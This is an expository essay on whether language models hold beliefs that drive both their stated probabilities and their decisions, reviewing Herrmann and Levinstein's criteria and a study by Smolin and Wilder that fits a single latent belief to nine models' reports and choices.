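In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. They point out that a model may have no preferences, that it can do little except produce text, and that researchers can't pay it for accurate forecasts. But researchers can read and edit its activations, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning something in the activations that marks a claim as true or false, or gives it a level of confidence, and that the model uses to produce its output.

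"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" sets four conditions for calling a model's internal representation a belief, which it can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about matters the model should know. Coherence requires it to respect logic and probability, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded, such as from "the cup is to the right of the dog" to "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires one method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the representation in producing its output.

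A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to recognise true sentences. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern marking truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

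The use condition connects belief with action. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers edited its activations so that it represented "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should take the newspaper instead. The main experiment they describe is less demanding. Marks and Tegmark edited a model's activations while asking it whether a statement was true, which tests whether the representation affects what the model reports, but not whether it affects what the model does.

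Others give behaviour more weight. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, considers both internal representations and dispositions to act, and finds the evidence indecisive. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* questions searching a model's internal mechanisms for beliefs without considering its behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein's doubts rest partly on how little models did in 2024, when it was fair to say that they did no long-term planning, but there is far more behaviour to study now.

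### Sixteen questions about each case

In a September 2026 study, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number can account for both what a model reports and how it acts. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a short profile of a patient from a US health survey and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and had to judge whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and had to judge whether the average response would be higher under condition A than condition B.

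For each case, the researchers gave the model 16 prompts. The table shows them for kidney disease.

| Kind of prompt | Number | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 3 | State a probability, choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or choose one of five probability ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening the patient or not |
| Stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
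| Error costs | 4 | Decide on screening when a missed case costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as a false alarm |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that gains 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not |

The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra. The others were two larger Gemma 3 models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers kept a case only if they could read all 16 replies, which excluded 37% of Llama's Werewolf cases but hardly any of the stronger models' cases. They fitted their statistical model on about 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest, so each test covered at most 100 cases.

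### The choice equation

The statistical model assigns each case a latent belief z, a single unobserved number between 0 and 1. For a decision prompt j, it assumes that

log-odds of acting = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z,

where acting means screening the patient, accepting the bet or whatever the prompt proposes. This is the equation from the first section, so βⱼ is the sensitivity and −αⱼ/βⱼ gives the log-odds of the decision threshold. The belief z belongs to the case and is the same for all 16 prompts, while αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the prompt and are the same for all cases. The slope βⱼ must be positive, so that a higher belief always makes acting more likely. The term αⱼ makes the model readier or less ready to act at every level of belief.

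When the prompt asks for a probability, a distribution of possible answers with average z replaces the equation. A precision parameter, which the researchers estimate from the data, sets how widely the answers vary. At a precision of 20, reports about a patient for whom z is 30% would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

The statistical model also assumes that, once z is fixed, the 16 responses are independent of one another. Any connection between what the language model says and what it does must therefore come from z. The curves can only rise, because if they could take any shape, a single decimal could list all the answers digit by digit, and one number would always be enough.

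### How well one number predicts the rest

The researchers inferred z from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. Their main score is concordance, which extends the AUROC to answers with more than two values. Guessing scores 0.5, as it does on the AUROC.

The most capable models had concordance of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and the latent belief explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their responses. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general capability. The strongest models came close to switching decisions at a fixed level of belief, while the weakest were more likely to act when belief was higher but did so inconsistently.

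In the best models, a single stated probability predicted decisions nearly as well as all the other responses together. Smolin and Wilder compare the two by concordance, after subtracting the 0.5 that guessing would score. For example, if the other responses together had a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone had 0.87, the stated probability would have 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of their predictive performance. The share was over 90% in the best models and considerably lower in weak ones. Imperfect reporting therefore seems to be a minor problem for capable models on these tasks, at least for ranking cases.

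Smolin and Wilder tested the two-state explanation by adding a second latent number that could influence a model's decisions but not its stated probability. If the models had acted on something they did not report, it should have shown up in their other decisions and made the missing decision easier to predict. Adding the number did not detectably improve predictions for any of the nine models in any of the three domains. More flexible curves made no difference either.

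That is good evidence against two states that often disagree, but weaker evidence against two that nearly always agree. If the states had a correlation of 0.95, only 10% of the variation in one would be left unexplained by the other, and that would be hard to detect in 100 test cases with noisy choices. The result does not refute Smets either, because someone asked for a probability may well give the figure she would bet on, in which case both the report and the decision come from his pignistic level.

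### Ranking and scale

A model can have a concordance of 1 and still not act as its stated probabilities require. Suppose it gives four patients probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and is prompted to screen anyone at 33.3% or more. It should screen three of them. If it screens only the patient at 80%, concordance is still 1, because that patient has a higher probability than the three it did not screen. A researcher could predict every decision from the stated probabilities, even though two of the decisions violate the instruction.

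The choice equation has the same tolerance. Because αⱼ and βⱼ are fitted separately for each prompt, they absorb any consistent difference between the threshold in the prompt and the one the model uses. So Smolin and Wilder also ran a stricter test, in which they replaced those separate terms with

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τⱼ),

where τⱼ is the threshold that the prompt implies, and α and β are now the same for every prompt. They fitted this equation on two of the three wordings and predicted decisions under the third, or fitted it on two domains and predicted decisions in the other. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 and the equation explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. Weaker models became much less predictable when the researchers had no examples of the same kind of decision.

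The study cannot distinguish a model that consistently understates its beliefs from one that acts at too low a threshold. The stated probability defines the scale of z, so the method treats the reports as right on average. Suppose a model halves every probability when it reports. If it is told to act at 33.3% and does so correctly on its true belief, it acts whenever it has reported 16.7% or more. The researchers will find a threshold of 16.7%, just as they would for an honest model that is too ready to act. This is the identification problem from the section on inferring credence from choices, and collecting more cases would not solve it.

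### The same decision in three wordings

The matched prompts help because they present the same decision problem as a threshold, a pair of error costs and a bet. A bet at r to 1 implies a threshold of 1/(r + 1), and so does a missed case that costs r times as much as a false alarm. When r is 2, the model should therefore act in all three versions if the probability is at least 33.3%.

One of the Werewolf cases falls exactly on this threshold. The model is given the viewpoint of a player called Alex, and six other players are still alive, two of them werewolves. Nothing said so far makes any of the six more suspect than the others, so each has a one-in-three chance of being a werewolf. A bet at 2 to 1 on any one of them breaks even, while a bet at 4 to 1 is clearly worth taking.

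Smolin and Wilder plot the thresholds of three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to acting at the threshold each prompt implied, and its threshold changed little with the wording. Qwen3 32B was further off and Gemma 3 4B further still, and their thresholds also depended on the wording. Models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt was worded as a bet than under the other wordings.

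Reluctance to bet could be a preference rather than a mistake, since a model that counted each lost point as two would accept the 2-to-1 bet only if its confidence was at least 50%. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether such framing effects are irrational.

The differences between wordings help show where the error arises. If a model misreported its belief but decided correctly, the mismatch between report and decision would be the same size under all three wordings, because each comparison uses the same report. If the threshold changes with the wording, at least part of the error must arise after the belief has formed, when the model turns it into a decision, unless the wording changes the belief itself. In that case, one would also expect the ranking of the cases to change.

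Smolin and Wilder suggest that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though these are not necessarily probabilities. Elsewhere in the paper, they say it may not be productive to think of early models as having beliefs at all. Both statements are consistent with the data, because it is a matter of judgement how closely belief and action must be linked for the word "belief" to be useful.

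### How reasoning changes the report

A model's belief about a case might be stored in its weights and so be the same in every conversation, or it might form as the model reasons. The researchers tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases per domain. Each model wrote five separate passages of reasoning about each case without being asked for a number. The researchers then asked for a probability five times after each passage, which gave 750 reports per model and domain.

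About half of the variance among reports on the same case came from differences in the passage the model had just written. If reports about a patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, differences between passages account for about 7 points, and repeated answers after the same passage still differ by about 7. The two components add as squares. The estimate of one half doesn't cover differences between cases, and neither model is among the strongest in the study.

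The researchers then collected all 16 responses after each of 20 passages per case. Reports and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed the same passage, and in some combinations the improvement was large. But responses that followed a different passage about the same case still had some predictive value, so the reasoning seems to adjust a view that stays largely the same across the model's conversations.

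### A shared impression of risk

A 70-year-old with diabetes is more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy 25-year-old. Any two responses that depend on age and diabetes will be correlated across patients, even if they have nothing else in common. Two clerks who had never met would show the same correlation if one used a risk chart to state probabilities and the other used an identical chart to order tests. A second latent number would not help predict their answers, because both charts are the same.

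So the high concordance could arise even if the model doesn't consult a single belief for both its reports and its decisions. A useful control would be to predict one model's decisions from another model's reports. If GLM-5's probabilities predicted GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions as well as Terra's own did, the latent number would mostly describe the patient. A simple risk score calculated from the profile could be used for a similar comparison. Predicting decisions under an unfamiliar wording does not rule out separate processes for reporting and deciding, since both would transfer to the new wording, though Smolin and Wilder regard such prediction as more than an ordinary statistical predictor could do.

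The experiment on reasoning goes further, because it compares responses to the same case. The patient's profile is identical after every passage, so it can't explain why responses match better when they follow the same passage. Something that varies between conversations must affect both report and decision. That could still be the text itself rather than a shared belief. A passage that ends by calling a player's behaviour suspicious might raise the stated probability and the chance of a vote against him through separate processes.

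An interpretationist would accept that a model has one belief even if separate mechanisms produce its stated confidence and its decisions, because together they behave just like an agent with one belief. The difference matters to an operator once something changes one mechanism and not the other. For example, training a model to sound less certain might change the mechanism behind its reports but not the one behind its decisions. Reports that had reliably predicted the model's decisions before the training would then stop doing so.

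Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use suggests a more decisive experiment. Researchers would find the internal representation that best tracks z, raise or lower it while the model considered a fixed case, and measure the stated probability and all 13 decisions. If one belief lies behind both, the latent beliefs inferred from the reports and from the decisions should move by about the same amount. If only the reports moved, the reports and decisions would depend on different states, even if they had agreed closely before.

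### How the result fits with earlier failures

In the diagnosis experiments of Yamin and colleagues, the models' decisions revealed information about patients that their stated probabilities left out. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check using the latent belief, z, in place of the stated probability. Their measure depends on how much an observer who knows z would revise the chance of disease on learning the decision. It averaged below 5% for the most capable models, which corresponds to a change of less than 2 percentage points when 18.2% of patients are ill, as in the test data. The measure would be about 17% for the 100 constructed patients who all received a report of 30%.

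The two findings are compatible, because a belief inferred from 16 responses can contain information that one report omits, as imperfect reporting predicts. However, the responses from which Smolin and Wilder inferred this belief, z, include the decision they were testing. Leaving the decision out would make the estimate noisier, and even a sincere model's decisions would then appear to use information that its belief lacked. But including it means that z already contains some of the decision's information about the patient, so this test is easier to pass than the one the models failed.

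Smolin and Wilder's strongest models are also newer, and all their prompts required the model to give its reasoning first. If a model has to reason about whether a probability is at least 20%, it will probably write down an estimate and compare it with 20%. Twelve of the 13 decisions came with a threshold, costs or odds that encourage this kind of calculation. Some of the agreement may therefore show only that a capable model arrives at a similar estimate each time it reasons through a case. It is weaker evidence about decisions that a model makes without stopping to estimate anything.

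The thresholds also covered only 5% to 33.3%, whereas the clearest failures in the penalty experiments came when models needed to be more than 90% sure before answering. A model could therefore respond properly to all of Smolin and Wilder's prompts and still answer too readily when mistakes are heavily penalised. The inconsistent bets on real events don't contradict the new result either, because the models were older and saw a market price only after stating their probabilities.

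The evidence that a single belief lies behind both report and action in capable models comes mainly from this study. Wilder is also an author of the diagnosis study, which supplied part of the theory. Tests by other groups would be most informative if they used thresholds above 50%, included decisions without written reasoning, and compared each model's reports with those of other models.

### From single decisions to long tasks

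Smolin and Wilder tested single decisions and say that other kinds of task remain to be studied. Each of their prompts identified the relevant claim, and all but one of the decision prompts gave a threshold or payoffs. An agent repairing a program or planning a delivery has to identify for itself that a claim bears on its next step. The models that stated an implanted belief when asked, but did not bring it up in coding tasks, failed to do this. Inferring a latent belief from their answers to direct questions would not have revealed that failure.

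If an agent acts in line with its belief in 95% of decisions, and its lapses are independent, the chance that it does so in 20 consecutive decisions is only 36%. A high score on single decisions is therefore much weaker evidence of consistency over a whole task, although many lapses will be harmless because the decision was close or the agent can reverse it.

The agent's belief will also change as it works. If one passage of reasoning can account for half of the variation in a model's reports on a fixed case, hours of reading files and test results could presumably change those reports much more. A probability reported at the start of the task, or in a fresh conversation without the agent's notes, may therefore differ from what the agent believes when it acts. An observer who compares its later actions with that probability could mistake a change of mind for a failure to act on its belief.
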